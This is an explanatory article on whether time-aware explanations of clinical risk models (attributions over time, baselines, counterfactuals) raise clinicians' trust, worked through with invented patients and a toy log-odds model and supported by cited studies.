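# Does explaining how symptoms change over time raise trust in medical prediction models?

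## The two kinds of explanation and the meaning of trust

A medical prediction model is a program that uses a patient's data to estimate the risk of an outcome, such as an infection or a sudden deterioration. Doctors have long used simple ones, such as the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease. Newer models are often built with machine learning, use many more inputs, and can't be written as an equation that a person could read. Developers therefore attach an explanation to the estimate. Most explanations list the inputs that mattered. Some also show when the inputs mattered, or which changes in them moved the estimate. It is unsettled whether this extra detail leads clinicians and patients to trust a model more, and whether it should.

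### Prediction models and feature attributions

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting studies of medical prediction models, distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate the probability that a patient has a condition now, from prognostic models, which estimate the probability that something will happen later. Doctors use the estimate to decide whether to order more tests, watch a patient more closely or start a treatment. The inputs, also called predictors, covariates or features, can come from patient history, physical examination, tests and past treatments, according to the *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)*.

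Some of these inputs are longitudinal data, meaning measurements or symptom reports from the same patient at several times. In *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms*, Yuan, Kabir and colleagues (2025) built a system that runs before each cancer treatment. It uses 218 features, including the patient's recent symptom scores, to estimate the risk that a given symptom will get markedly worse within 30 days.

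A model can have longitudinal data without using its order. It may take only the latest reading or a summary of the earlier ones, or it may take the whole sequence. Yuan and colleagues tried a neural network designed for sequences and got no improvement over a simpler method. In other models, the order plainly matters. In *OrdShap*, Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025) tested a model that predicts from a patient's sequence of tests and medications whether a hospital stay will last three days or more. For one patient, the model predicted a shorter stay, but when they shuffled the same entries, the prediction often changed to a longer one.

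The most common way to explain a single prediction is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered that prediction. Most methods compare the model's output for the patient's actual value with its output for a neutral reference value, called the baseline. Attributions describe the model, so a large number for temperature means that temperature strongly affected the model's estimate, not that the fever will cause the outcome. Some attributions also describe the model inaccurately. In *Before the Clinic*, Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025) use the word faithfulness for accuracy about the model, and say that an explanation should represent how the model arrives at its output instead of offering a plausible story after the fact.

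### Two patients with the same symptoms today

Two invented patients, A and B, each keep a symptom diary on their phones. *An mHealth App and System Architecture for Respiratory Disease Management* describes a real app that prompts people with asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting lung disease) to fill in a similar diary every day. Today both A and B enter a breathlessness of 4 out of 10 and a temperature of 38 °C. Their diaries are identical except that three days ago A's breathlessness was 1 and B's was 4.

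On the scale that Yuan and colleagues used, a score of 1 is mild, a score of 4 is moderate, and a rise of three points or more counts as a deterioration. By that standard, A has deteriorated and B has not. *Machine learning and deep learning for predicting acute exacerbation* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of models that predict COPD flare-ups, uses the standard definition of a flare-up as symptoms that worsen over a few days, and at most fourteen. The difference between A and B could therefore matter a good deal to a doctor, because a score of 4 might signal a flare-up in A but an ordinary week in B.

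A static explanation has one entry per feature and does not show when or how the feature changed. A time-aware explanation shows when inputs mattered, or which changes over time moved the prediction. For a model that uses the whole diary, the two might read as follows.

| | Static explanation | Time-aware explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | Breathlessness (4 out of 10) and temperature (38 °C) raised the estimated risk. | Breathlessness raised the estimated risk, mainly because it went from 1 to 4 in three days. Today's temperature raised it too. |
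| Patient B | Breathlessness (4 out of 10) and temperature (38 °C) raised the estimated risk. | Breathlessness raised the estimated risk, because it is at 4 now. It has not changed in three days, and no recent rise added to the risk. Today's temperature raised it too. |

The static wording is the same for both patients, but the importance values behind it may differ. *DynSurvX* (Nguyen and Guilloux, 2026), a method for explaining predictions of survival time, first treats a patient's whole history of one measurement as a single feature with one importance value. Breathlessness could then get a larger value for A than for B even though both rows show a 4, and a reader of the list could not see why. Nguyen and Guilloux also object that a single value does not show when the history influenced the prediction, so they split the history into time intervals and give each interval its own value.

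If the model uses only today's entries, however, A and B get the same estimate and the static explanation is complete. A time-aware explanation of that model should give the earlier days no weight. Any display suggesting that A's rise affected the estimate would be wrong, even if it looked sensible to a doctor.

Time-aware explanations differ in how directly they describe change. Some split the credit for a prediction among days, as Nguyen and Guilloux do among intervals. A then gets one number for today's 4 and another for the 1 of three days ago, and the reader has to work out that the value rose. Bakumenko and colleagues envision something closer to a description of change. In their example, the explanation identifies that a patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, fell steadily over the six hours before a high-risk prediction, instead of only flagging the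 latest value.

The distinction between static and time-aware explanations is also less clear than the table suggests, because developers can turn a change into a feature. Glyde, Blythin and colleagues (2024), in *Exacerbation predictive modelling using real-world data from the myCOPD app*, used diary entries to forecast flare-ups of COPD one to eight days ahead. One of their twelve features was the patient's current score on a health questionnaire minus that patient's average score on days marked as normal, and in one of their two models it was the most important feature. A plain list for that model could contain the entry "change in score". The list would look like a static explanation, but by the definition above it is time-aware, because the entry describes a change that moved the prediction. Comparing the two kinds of explanation therefore requires looking at the entries as well as the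 format.

Static explanations came first because attribution methods were easier to apply to static data. *What went wrong and when?* (2020), which introduced an early method for attributing predictions to particular moments, notes that most attribution methods started with static data such as images and need careful adaptation before they work on sequences.

### Three meanings of "temporal"

Papers and product descriptions apply the word "temporal" to three displays that are easy to confuse.

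One kind of explanation is a chart of the patient's past readings. For A, it would show breathlessness rising from 1 to 4. The chart is useful to a doctor, but it involves no model, so it would look the same whether the model used the rise, the model used only today's entry, or there was no model.

Another is a chart of past risk scores. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* shows a hospital patient's score climbing over 24 hours, passing an amber threshold more and more often, and setting off the first red alert within 12 hours of transfer to intensive care. The chart shows the score at each time but not what changed it. A model with no memory can produce the same rising curve, so the curve alone doesn't show that the model tracks the patient's course. If a model uses only the current day's breathlessness rating, and that rating is 1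 on Monday and 4 on Thursday, its risk score will be higher on Thursday even though it doesn't use any information about change over time.

Only an attribution spread over time explains how the model used the patient's history. It divides the credit for one prediction among readings at different moments, or assigns some of it to a change. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, show readings and attributions separately. For patients in intensive care, they draw a bar for the patient's actual condition, a map of the past seven days of readings, and separate maps of attributions. With several common methods, the attribution map is almost empty except at the current moment, which nobody could have guessed from the readings. Yadav and Subbian consider this a failing of the methods.

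Working systems tend to merge the three. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, describe AICare, an interface used at hospitals in China for patients on long-term dialysis and women at risk of preterm birth. Its main graph plots the risk score at each visit, overlays past laboratory values, and sizes each value's marker by its importance to the prediction. A clinician who likes the graph may be responding to any of these elements. *Visualizing and Interpreting Temporal Care Team Dynamics for Cancer Survival Risk Analysis* (2026) instead presents the risk curve and the weekly feature attributions in separate linked views.

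In early interviews for AICare, clinicians rejected models that gave only a single static risk score and wanted to see the patient's "trajectory". Their objection was to the lone score, and a chart of past scores or past readings might have met it, so the interviews do not show that clinicians wanted time-aware explanations.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on decisions made with AI advice, treats trust as an attitude, the user's view that a system will help in an uncertain situation. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaire ratings. Reliance is how the user acts on the advice, and researchers measure it by recording decisions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, treating trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability and reliance as acting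 on the advice.

Trust and reliance are related. A much-cited review, *Trust in automation* (2004), argues that trust guides reliance especially when a system is too complex for its users to understand completely, as most clinical models are. But people's trust in a model doesn't always match how they use it. A nurse may doubt a model but follow it because the ward's protocol requires it, or rate it highly but use her own judgement instead. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's stated reliance on an AI system and how often they took its advice was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

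Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis stress that appropriate reliance depends on telling good advice from bad, case by case. Someone who accepts all the advice of a highly accurate model will mostly decide correctly without making that distinction, so how often users agree with a model is a poor measure of appropriate reliance. Agreement may not even involve reliance, as when a doctor has already judged A to be at high risk before the model predicts the same. In 20 of the 22 experiments in their review, people were asked for a decision before they saw the advice and again afterwards.

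More trust is therefore not always better, as the flare-up model of Glyde and colleagues shows. The more sensitive of their two versions caught 67% of the flare-ups in the test data, but only about 5 in every 100 of its alarms came before one. A patient who came to trust the alarms more would mostly be worrying for nothing. The model's all-clears were correct 98.9% of the time. That is only slightly better than a program that always gave the all-clear, which would have been right nearly 98% of the time because only about 2% of all the diary records came before a flare-up. It makes sense to trust the model's all-clears more than its alarms, and a single trust rating cannot show that difference.

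Users also can't simply look up how trustworthy a model is. Xiao and colleagues found 13 recent studies of models for COPD flare-ups and judged all of them to be at high risk of bias. Only two of the studies had tested their model on patients from outside the original data.

*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two sources of trust. Users may trust a model because they can follow its reasoning and it matches their own, or because they have seen it perform well or read a sound evaluation of it. A time-aware explanation affects the first kind of trust, but it gives no evidence of how well the model performs. For example, describing when A's breathlessness rose does not show that 95 in 100 alarms are false.

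Raising trust through better explanations is therefore not always an improvement. Suppose two groups of clinicians see the same predictions from the same model, one group with static explanations and the other with time-aware ones. The model is equally accurate for both groups, so if the second group trusts it more whether its predictions are right or wrong, that is an improvement only if the first group trusted it too little. If trust rose mainly when the model was right, that would be an improvement regardless, but there is no guarantee of this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice with and without written explanations, the explanations led people to follow correct advice somewhat more often but did not help them reject wrong advice.

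### Three questions in one

The question of whether explaining change over time raises trust therefore contains three, and they call for different evidence.

Interviews, ratings of displays and choices between them can show whether users prefer temporal detail. Preference is the easiest thing to measure but the least informative about trust, since people can enjoy a chart without trusting the model behind it any more.

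To test whether temporal detail raises trust in the model, researchers have to show people the same predictions with and without the detail, hold everything else constant, and then ask how much people trust the model or watch whether they follow it. A rating of the display can't replace either measure.

The only useful evidence on whether the added trust is deserved is how people act when the model is right and, separately, when it is wrong.

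The answers can differ even for a single patient. Suppose that A tapped 1 by mistake three days ago and had been at 4 all week. The model's estimate is then too high because it relies on a rise that never happened. A time-aware explanation shows the nurse that rise. If she spoke to A three days ago, she will probably spot the mistake and discount the estimate, which the static list would have given her no reason to do. If she did not, the jump of three points in three days gives her a persuasive reason to believe a wrong estimate. She might say afterwards that she liked the display in either case.

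## Computing a static and a time-aware explanation of the same prediction

A static and a time-aware explanation can come out of the same calculation. They differ in how finely the calculation divides the inputs, and often in the baseline it compares them with. An invented model, small enough to work by hand, shows both effects for patients A and B:

log-odds = −4 + 0.5 × (breathlessness today) + 0.6 × (breathlessness today − breathlessness three days ago) + 0.4 × (temperature − 37)

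Log-odds are another way of writing a probability. They suit a model that adds up contributions, because any total converts to a risk between 0% and 100%. A log-odds value of z corresponds to a risk of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), so zero means a risk of 50% and negative values mean a risk below 50%.

Patient A's breathlessness score is 4 today, up from 1 three days ago, and their temperature is 38 °C. The model gives −4 + 2 + 1.8 + 0.4 = 0.2, a risk of 55%. Patient B has the same readings today but already scored 4 three days ago, so the term for the rise in breathlessness is 0 instead of 1.8. B's total is therefore −1.6, a risk of 17%, and the difference between the two totals comes entirely from A's rise.

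### One number per feature

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In a prediction model the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. A feature that is "absent" takes its baseline value. The method brings the features in one at a time, notes how far the prediction moves as each arrives, repeats this for every possible order of arrival, and averages. In symbols, the value for feature i out of n features is

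φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the prediction when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Patient A's prediction can be explained using two features, breathlessness (both days together) and temperature, with a baseline of no breathlessness on either day and 37 °C. The model predicts a risk of 1.8% at that baseline. Changing breathlessness to A's values first raises the risk to 45.0%, and then changing temperature raises it to 55.0%. Changing temperature first raises the risk to only 2.7%, and then changing breathlessness raises it to 55.0%. Breathlessness therefore adds 43.2 percentage points in one order and 52.3 in the other, an average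 of 47.8. Temperature adds an average of about 5.4. The two averages add up to the 53.2 points between the baseline risk and A's risk.

The order matters there only because risk is a curved function of the log-odds. This model adds its terms on the log-odds scale, so on that scale each feature gets the same credit in any order. Breathlessness gets 0.5 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = +3.8 for A and 0.5 × 4 = +2.0 for B, and temperature gets +0.4 for both.

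Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced for neural networks, reach a similar result by a different route. A gradient is a slope: how much the prediction changes when one input changes slightly. The method moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the patient's actual values x, averages the slope for each input along the way, and multiplies it by the distance that input travelled:

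IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here F is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient's values. The method attributes 48.1 points of A's risk to breathlessness and 5.1 to temperature, which differs slightly from the Shapley split. On the log-odds scale, the slopes are constant and the two methods give the same split.

Both methods satisfy completeness, meaning that the entries add up to the prediction minus the prediction at the baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that the size and sign of an attribution have meaning because of completeness. A's +3.8 means that breathlessness accounts for 3.8 of the 4.2 units between A's prediction and the prediction for an imaginary patient with no breathlessness and a normal temperature.

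### One number per feature and day

The time-aware explanation treats each feature on each day as a separate input. The formulas stay the same, but the result is a grid with a row for each feature and a column for each day. In the invented model, today's breathlessness appears in two terms, so its total weight is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. The reading from three days ago has a weight of −0.6.

| Log-odds, against a baseline of zero breathlessness and 37 °C | Patient A | Patient B |
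|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness, single entry | +3.8 | +2.0 |
| Breathlessness today | +4.4 | +4.4 |
| Breathlessness three days ago | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| Temperature today | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Estimate minus baseline estimate | +4.2 | +2.4 |

The second and third rows add up to the first, but a nurse who sees −2.4 beside B's earlier breathlessness could easily and wrongly conclude that being breathless three days ago protected B, or that B has been getting better. The model subtracts the earlier reading to measure change, so a high earlier reading makes today's 4 look less like a new deterioration. The −2.4 cancels part of today's +4.4, which is so large because it is calculated as if breathlessness had risen from zero.

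Statisticians know a similar problem with suppressors, which are inputs that have no association with the outcome but help a model by cancelling a disturbance in another input. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example. One measurement contains the signal plus a disturbance, another contains only the disturbance, and the model subtracts the second from the first. The weights are 1 and −1, so the two measurements look equally important although only the first contains the signal. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a medical example, in which a model diagnoses a disease better by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex from a blood marker or similar measurement.

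Changing the attribution method doesn't remove the problem. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists Shapley values, integrated gradients and several other popular methods among those that assign importance to suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) gives a two-feature example in which integrated gradients assign the suppressor a non-zero score for any baseline that differs from the patient's values.

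The comparison with the diary is imperfect because breathlessness three days ago may well be associated with a flare-up. The negative entry is also accurate about the model, since a higher reading three days ago would lower today's estimate, but it is misleading if read as a statement about the patient.

The grid also has no cell for A's rise, the +1.8 that separates A from B. If A's breathlessness had been 0 three days ago instead of 1, the rise would have been steeper and the risk would have been 69%, but the entry for that day would have been zero. That entry would also be zero if the model ignored that day altogether. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues more generally that what matters in a sequence model is how a value at one time relates to values at other times, which a separate score for each cell can't show.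 Yadav and Subbian likewise found that such grids make it harder to see how gradual changes contribute to an outcome.

Shapley values for a grid also take a lot of computing power, because the number of combinations doubles with every cell. Twelve features over seven days make 84 cells and about 2 × 10²⁵ combinations. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) reduces the work by sampling combinations and grouping old entries that barely affect the prediction. It can give Shapley values for whole features, whole time steps, or single cells. These three sets of values need not agree in a model with interactions, since the Shapley value of a group generally differs from the sum of its members' values. With integrated gradients, a feature's value is always the sum of its cells' values if the baseline stays the same.

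Keeping only the latest column of the grid gives a static list with less computation. *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine* (2026) shows this for an intensive care patient with septic shock, a life-threatening fall in blood pressure caused by infection. One panel ranks the five variables with the largest integrated gradients at the current time step, and a panel beside it shows the largest integrated gradients at each earlier step.

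A latest-column list would be a poor static explanation for A and B. It gives breathlessness +4.4 and temperature +0.4 for both patients, so their lists are identical although one has a risk of 55% and the other 17%. Summing over the days gives +3.8 and +2.0, which at least shows a difference. A latest-column list could also leave out much of a real model's score. Bento and colleagues explained a model that detects criminals taking over bank accounts, and the most recent event contributed on average only 41% of the score for flagged cases. A time-aware explanation will therefore look better against a latest-column list than against a summed one, and the two comparisons shouldn't count as the same experiment.

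### What the choice of baseline does

A baseline of zero is easy to understand for a symptom score, but most clinical measurements have no obvious equivalent. A living patient can't have a blood pressure of zero, for example. *GRAIL* (2026), a method for explaining predictions from heart tracings and similar signals, points out that a stretch of a time series has no natural "off" state, and that the arbitrary replacement often dominates the explanation. Bento and colleagues use each feature's average value in the training data as the baseline. Another option is to carry the patient's earlier value forward, as though nothing had changed.

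If the average breathlessness in the training data is 2, the same model and diaries give three different sets of entries for breathlessness.

| Baseline for breathlessness | A, today | A, three days ago | B, today | B, three days ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on both days | +4.4 | −0.6 | +4.4 | −2.4 |
| Average of 2 on both days | +2.2 | +0.6 | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| Own value from three days ago, carried forward | +3.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

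A's entry for three days ago changes from negative to positive between the first two rows. A reading of 1 is high compared with zero, so it lowers the estimate, but it is low compared with an average of 2, so it then raises the estimate. A display that coloured one entry blue and the other red would be correct both times, but few clinicians would guess that the colour depends on a setting the developer chose.

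The carried-forward baseline gives the clearest result for change. For A, it replaces today's breathlessness score of 4 with the 1 from three days ago and keeps today's temperature of 38 °C. The estimate is then 4%, and the change in breathlessness accounts for the remaining +3.3. For B, the replacement changes nothing, so the entry is 0. This baseline also removes the confusing negative numbers, because its earlier reading is the same as the diary's.

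But a clinician could also easily misread B's zero as meaning that the model ignores B's breathlessness. The breathlessness still adds 2.0 to the log-odds compared with a patient who has none. The zero means only that it hasn't changed since three days ago, which helps explain why the risk rose but not why it is as high as it is.

There are also two defensible ways to measure how much A's rise mattered. A scores 1.8 higher than B, who has the same reading today but no rise. A also scores 3.3 higher than A would have if the reading had stayed at 1, because today's reading would then be lower too. In this model, a developer could show the first difference directly by listing "level today" (+2.0 for both patients) and "rise over three days" (+1.8 for A, 0 for B). This is probably the easiest version to read, but it is possible only because the model has an explicit term for the rise, which a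 neural network usually lacks.

### Explaining a rise in risk

The carried-forward baseline comes from *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019). They considered a hospital doctor who examines a patient on the morning round and later gets an alert that the patient's risk of dying has risen. Dozens or hundreds of new results may have come in by then, so the explanation should point to the few that account for the rise. They adapted several attribution methods to find them.

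Time restriction, the simplest adaptation, computes the attributions as usual and then sets every entry outside the period of interest to zero. Here, that period is the hours since the round. This keeps older information out of the explanation but doesn't distinguish a new problem from a continuing one. For example, if the period starts just after the reading from three days ago, A and B both keep their +4.4 for today.

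Temporal integrated gradients use the carried-forward baseline. In one of Hardt and colleagues' examples, a patient's temperature was 98 °F at the last visit and is 102 °F now. A small change around 102 °F might barely affect the estimate, so a plain gradient would be close to zero. But the estimate may change sharply at the fever threshold of 100.4 °F, and averaging the gradient over the whole range from 98 °F to 102 °F captures that change. The pattern of measurements is also informative, since doctors often order a test only because they are worried, so the method keeps the original pattern and carries forward only the values.

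The third adaptation uses the risk estimates themselves. Hardt and colleagues fed test results into their model one at a time and credited each change in the estimate, p(t) − p(t−1), to the result that arrived at that step. The credits add up exactly to the total rise. However, the estimates jump around from step to step, which makes the credits noisy. The researchers therefore trained the model with a penalty on the squared size of these changes, and called the result smoothed discrete-time derivatives. This fix is more invasive than the other two because it changes the model to make it easier to explain.

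The comparison used MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records that includes intensive care. An alert went off when a patient's estimated risk of dying in hospital had risen by at least half since 12 hours after admission and had reached at least 20%. One intensive care doctor and two medical students rated 40 alerts between them. For each alert, they saw the patient's chart up to the 12-hour point and, in random order, the three new results that each method had picked. They rated how likely each result was to show that the patient had got worse, on a five-point scale. Precision is the share of a method's picks that they rated in the top two categories.

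| Method | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.47 to 0.68 |
| Odds ratio, time-restricted | 0.52 | 0.42 to 0.62 |
| Smoothed discrete-time derivatives | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| Time-restricted gradients | 0.31 | 0.23 to 0.39 |
| Random choice | 0.24 | 0.16 to 0.33 |

Temporal integrated gradients clearly did better than time-restricted gradients, which were hardly distinguishable from random choice. Since both methods use gradients and look at the same period, this is decent evidence that the baseline helps. The lead of temporal integrated gradients over the odds ratio is well within the uncertainty. Two other simple statistics also scored 0.52.

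The odds ratio is awkward to compare with the other explanation methods because it doesn't examine a model. It measures how much more common a result in a given range is among patients who died. A method can therefore pick results that doctors find relevant without describing what the model did. Hardt and colleagues' explanations may also fail to reflect how the alerts were produced, as they acknowledge, because one model raised the alerts and other models supplied the explanations.

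They also tested the methods on kidney injury, where the definition of the condition determines the right answer. An explanation counted as correct if it ranked a recent creatinine or urine result highest. In 100 cases, temporal integrated gradients scored 0.55, the time-restricted odds ratio 0.53 and time-restricted gradients 0.52, compared with 0.10 for random choice, so the large advantage of temporal integrated gradients over plain gradients had almost disappeared.

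One case shows the temporal integrated gradients method at its best. The predicted risk for a patient with suspected sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, rose from 62.3% to 86.2%. To explain the rise, the method picked low urine output, a diastolic blood pressure of 55 and a mean blood pressure of 74. Neither pressure was low enough on its own to require emergency action, but both had fallen after hours at 72 and 95. The raters accepted all three picks. A version of the odds ratio picked a fever, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%. The raters rejected the oxygen level, which had already been 100% before the rise.

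The raters judged only whether a test result was a sign of deterioration, so none of this measured trust or reliance. Hardt and colleagues wrote that it would take a user study in a clinical setting to find out whether the explanations help with decisions, and more work to make sure they don't create unjustified trust.

### Methods since 2019

Later work also explains changes in a prediction. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaSHAP*, observe that a sepsis risk of 40% is good news for a patient who was at 70% and bad news for one who was at 10%. Their method computes Shapley values for the newest readings only, with the previous readings carried forward as the baseline, and the values add up to the change that the new readings made to the prediction. If A's breathlessness went 1, 2, 3, 4 over the four days, the explanation would compare today with yesterday and credit today's reading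 with only +1.1. A gradual decline, which a doctor might most want to know about, would be split across several explanations that each show a small part of it.

In *Delta-XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) allow a longer gap between the two predictions. Their version of integrated gradients, called SWING, starts from the patient's recent past instead of from zeros and moves towards the present through the patient's actual sequences of readings. Its entries add up to the actual change in the estimate, whereas those in temporal integrated gradients add up to the difference between today's estimate and what it would have been if the readings had not changed. SWING scored best on most measures of faithfulness in two intensive care datasets. Ordinary integrated gradients, adapted to explain changes, also beat several newer and more elaborate methods.

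*Delta-XAI* also shows that the estimate of a model with a fixed window can change because an old reading has dropped out of the window. Suppose again that A's diary reads 1, 2, 3, 4, and that tomorrow's entry is another 4. The model will then compare tomorrow's reading with the 2 instead of the 1, and the risk will fall from 55% to 40%, although A feels no better. An accurate explanation would have to attribute that fall to the 1 leaving the window.

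Other researchers have tried to improve the grid itself. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) addresses a flaw in the straight path that integrated gradients take from a baseline of zero. The path scales all the readings by the same factor. Halfway along, A's readings are 0.5 and 2, still a fourfold rise, so the method never tests how the model responds when the relation between the days changes. Some of the scaled sequences may also be unlike anything in the training data. TIMING keeps randomly chosen stretches of the record at their actual values while it scales the rest, and averages the results over many such choices.

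TIMING did modestly better than ordinary integrated gradients in the main medical test, predicting deaths in MIMIC-III. Jang and colleagues removed the 50 most important cells one at a time and added up how far the prediction moved. TIMING scored 0.366 and integrated gradients scored 0.342, each with a standard error of 0.021. But TIMING loses completeness, so its entries no longer have to sum to a particular value. It wouldn't help the nurse with patient B either. The log-odds in the invented model have constant slopes, so TIMING would return the same +4.4 and −2.4.

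Another fix is to split each entry into a part for the value and a part for its timing. Hill and colleagues shuffle the order of a patient's record and recompute each item's contribution in each position. An item's average over all positions is its value importance, and the slope from early to late positions is its position importance. With zero as the baseline, A's reading of 4 contributes +4.4 to the log-odds if it comes today and −2.4 if it comes three days ago. This gives it a value importance of +1.0 and a position importance of +6.8. The difference correctly indicates that the timing of the 4 matters far more than its presence, since swapping A's two readings would cut the risk from 55% to below 1%.

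*Explaining Temporal Effects in Sepsis Prediction*, a 2025 workshop paper, applies a similar split to sepsis models in a method called Positional Explanation. The method got higher faithfulness scores than existing methods on versions of GPT-2 and Mamba, two designs first developed for text. A 2026 follow-up, *Interpreting Sepsis Prediction through Positional Explanation*, calls the two parts a "what" score and a "when" score and reports closer agreement with clinical expertise.

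A "when" score can show that a high reading counts for more because it is recent, but it doesn't describe how symptoms changed. A recent high reading may follow either a sudden rise or a week of steady symptoms. B's 4 has the same value importance and position importance as A's because the calculation multiplies the same reading by the same weights.

### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactuals describe a change to the input that would have led to a different prediction, rather than scoring how much each part of the input contributed. In *What-If Explanations Over Time*, a survey of methods for time series, Schlegel and Seidl (2026) give the example of a patient whose heart rate record a model classes as "at risk" but would class as normal if one spike were slightly lower. Methods usually search for an altered record that gets the desired prediction while staying as close as possible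 to the original. Some instead find a similar case with the other outcome and copy the decisive stretch from it.

In the invented model, the threshold for concern is 20% and diary scores are whole numbers. If A's breathlessness today were 2 instead of 4, the risk would be 12%. If A's breathlessness three days ago had been 4 instead of 1, the risk would be 17%, and A's diary would be the same as B's. The first counterfactual is the smaller change, so a search for the closest alternative would return it, but it leaves out the rise in breathlessness. The second shows that the rise affects the prediction, but telling patients they would be at lower risk if they had been more breathless three days ago sounds absurd.

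Plausibility is also harder to maintain in time series. Schlegel and Seidl stress that altering one moment may require matching changes at others, since a heart tracing with a single edited point can have a peak that no heart would produce. A diary has the same problem on a smaller scale. Lowering A's breathlessness today gives a believable record if yesterday's entry was 3, but if it was 6, the altered record would describe a sudden recovery. Such recoveries may be rare among real patients, which would make the model's estimate less reliable.

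## Checking that a time-aware explanation describes the model

A display can present patient A's rise in breathlessness as a reason for the prediction even when the model uses only today's entries. Because the rise is real and worrying, a nurse has no way of noticing the mistake. If clinicians trusted this model more than one explained with a static list, the researchers would only have measured the appeal of a convincing story about the patient. They therefore need to check the explanation against the model before any user study.

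*Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) argues that plausible but unfaithful explanations may produce misplaced confidence. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *Quality Without Usefulness*, where two language models stood in for non-expert readers and judged forecasts of a household's electricity use. Written explanations made the judges more confident but no more accurate, and explanations written for other cases raised confidence about as much as the matching ones. Since the judges weren't people, this is only weak evidence about clinicians.

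High accuracy doesn't show that a model uses the patient's history, either, because a model could ignore the order of events and still score well. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, predicted deaths from the first 48 hours of intensive care records. Pike measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Models that relied mainly on the latest readings scored 0.849 on later patients from the same hospital, and adding summaries of how the readings had changed raised this to 0.870. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026), a baseline with no information about the order of events scored 0.864 on a similar task, compared with 0.914 for a predictor built on a sequence model.

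### Shuffling or freezing the history

The simplest check is to change the patient's history while keeping today's readings the same. Replacing A's earlier readings with today's 4 makes A's diary the same as B's. In the invented model, A's risk then falls to B's 17%, so the rise affects the estimate. If the estimate did not change, an explanation that attributed A's higher risk to the rise would be false.

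Shuffling suits longer records, but the latest reading has to stay in place. Swapping A's two readings, for example, also lowers today's breathlessness, and even a model with no memory would react to that.

Real models vary a lot in how they respond to shuffling. In *Large language models surpass domain-specific architectures for antepartum electronic fetal monitoring analysis* (2025), shuffling the recordings over time lowered every model's score, by 2% to about 20%. In *EBES* (2024), shuffling made no significant difference on some real datasets but clearly worsened a model's performance on MIMIC-III. The scale of the shuffle also matters. When *ExBEHRT* (2023) shuffled diagnoses, procedures and lab results within each hospital visit, the model made the same prediction for a patient about 98% to 99% of the time. The model evidently makes little use of the order within a visit, but it may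 still use the order of the visits.

If changing the order of the data changes the prediction, the model uses order somewhere, but the explanation may still attribute the prediction to the wrong feature or the wrong days. *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (2021) describes a narrower test. It shuffles one feature within one time window and checks whether the model's errors change more than expected by chance.

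The order of entries in a record can also reflect how staff work. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) compared a sequence model's performance on correctly ordered and shuffled medical codes from about 63,000 older patients in UK primary care. With the correct order, the model performed better overall but missed more hospital admissions. The paper suggests this is because doctors often code a long-standing condition fully at the first diagnosis and don't repeat the code at later visits. Pike likewise found that the timing and frequency of measurements improved predictions at the original hospital but gave no clear benefit when the model was used at other hospitals. An accurate time-aware explanation of such a model could still describe staff habits more than the patient's symptoms.

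Shuffling can mislead by creating records that no patient could have, such as a blood pressure that jumps up and down every hour. The prediction may then change only because the input is strange. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) describes ways to measure this problem, for example by estimating how likely the altered records would be among real ones.

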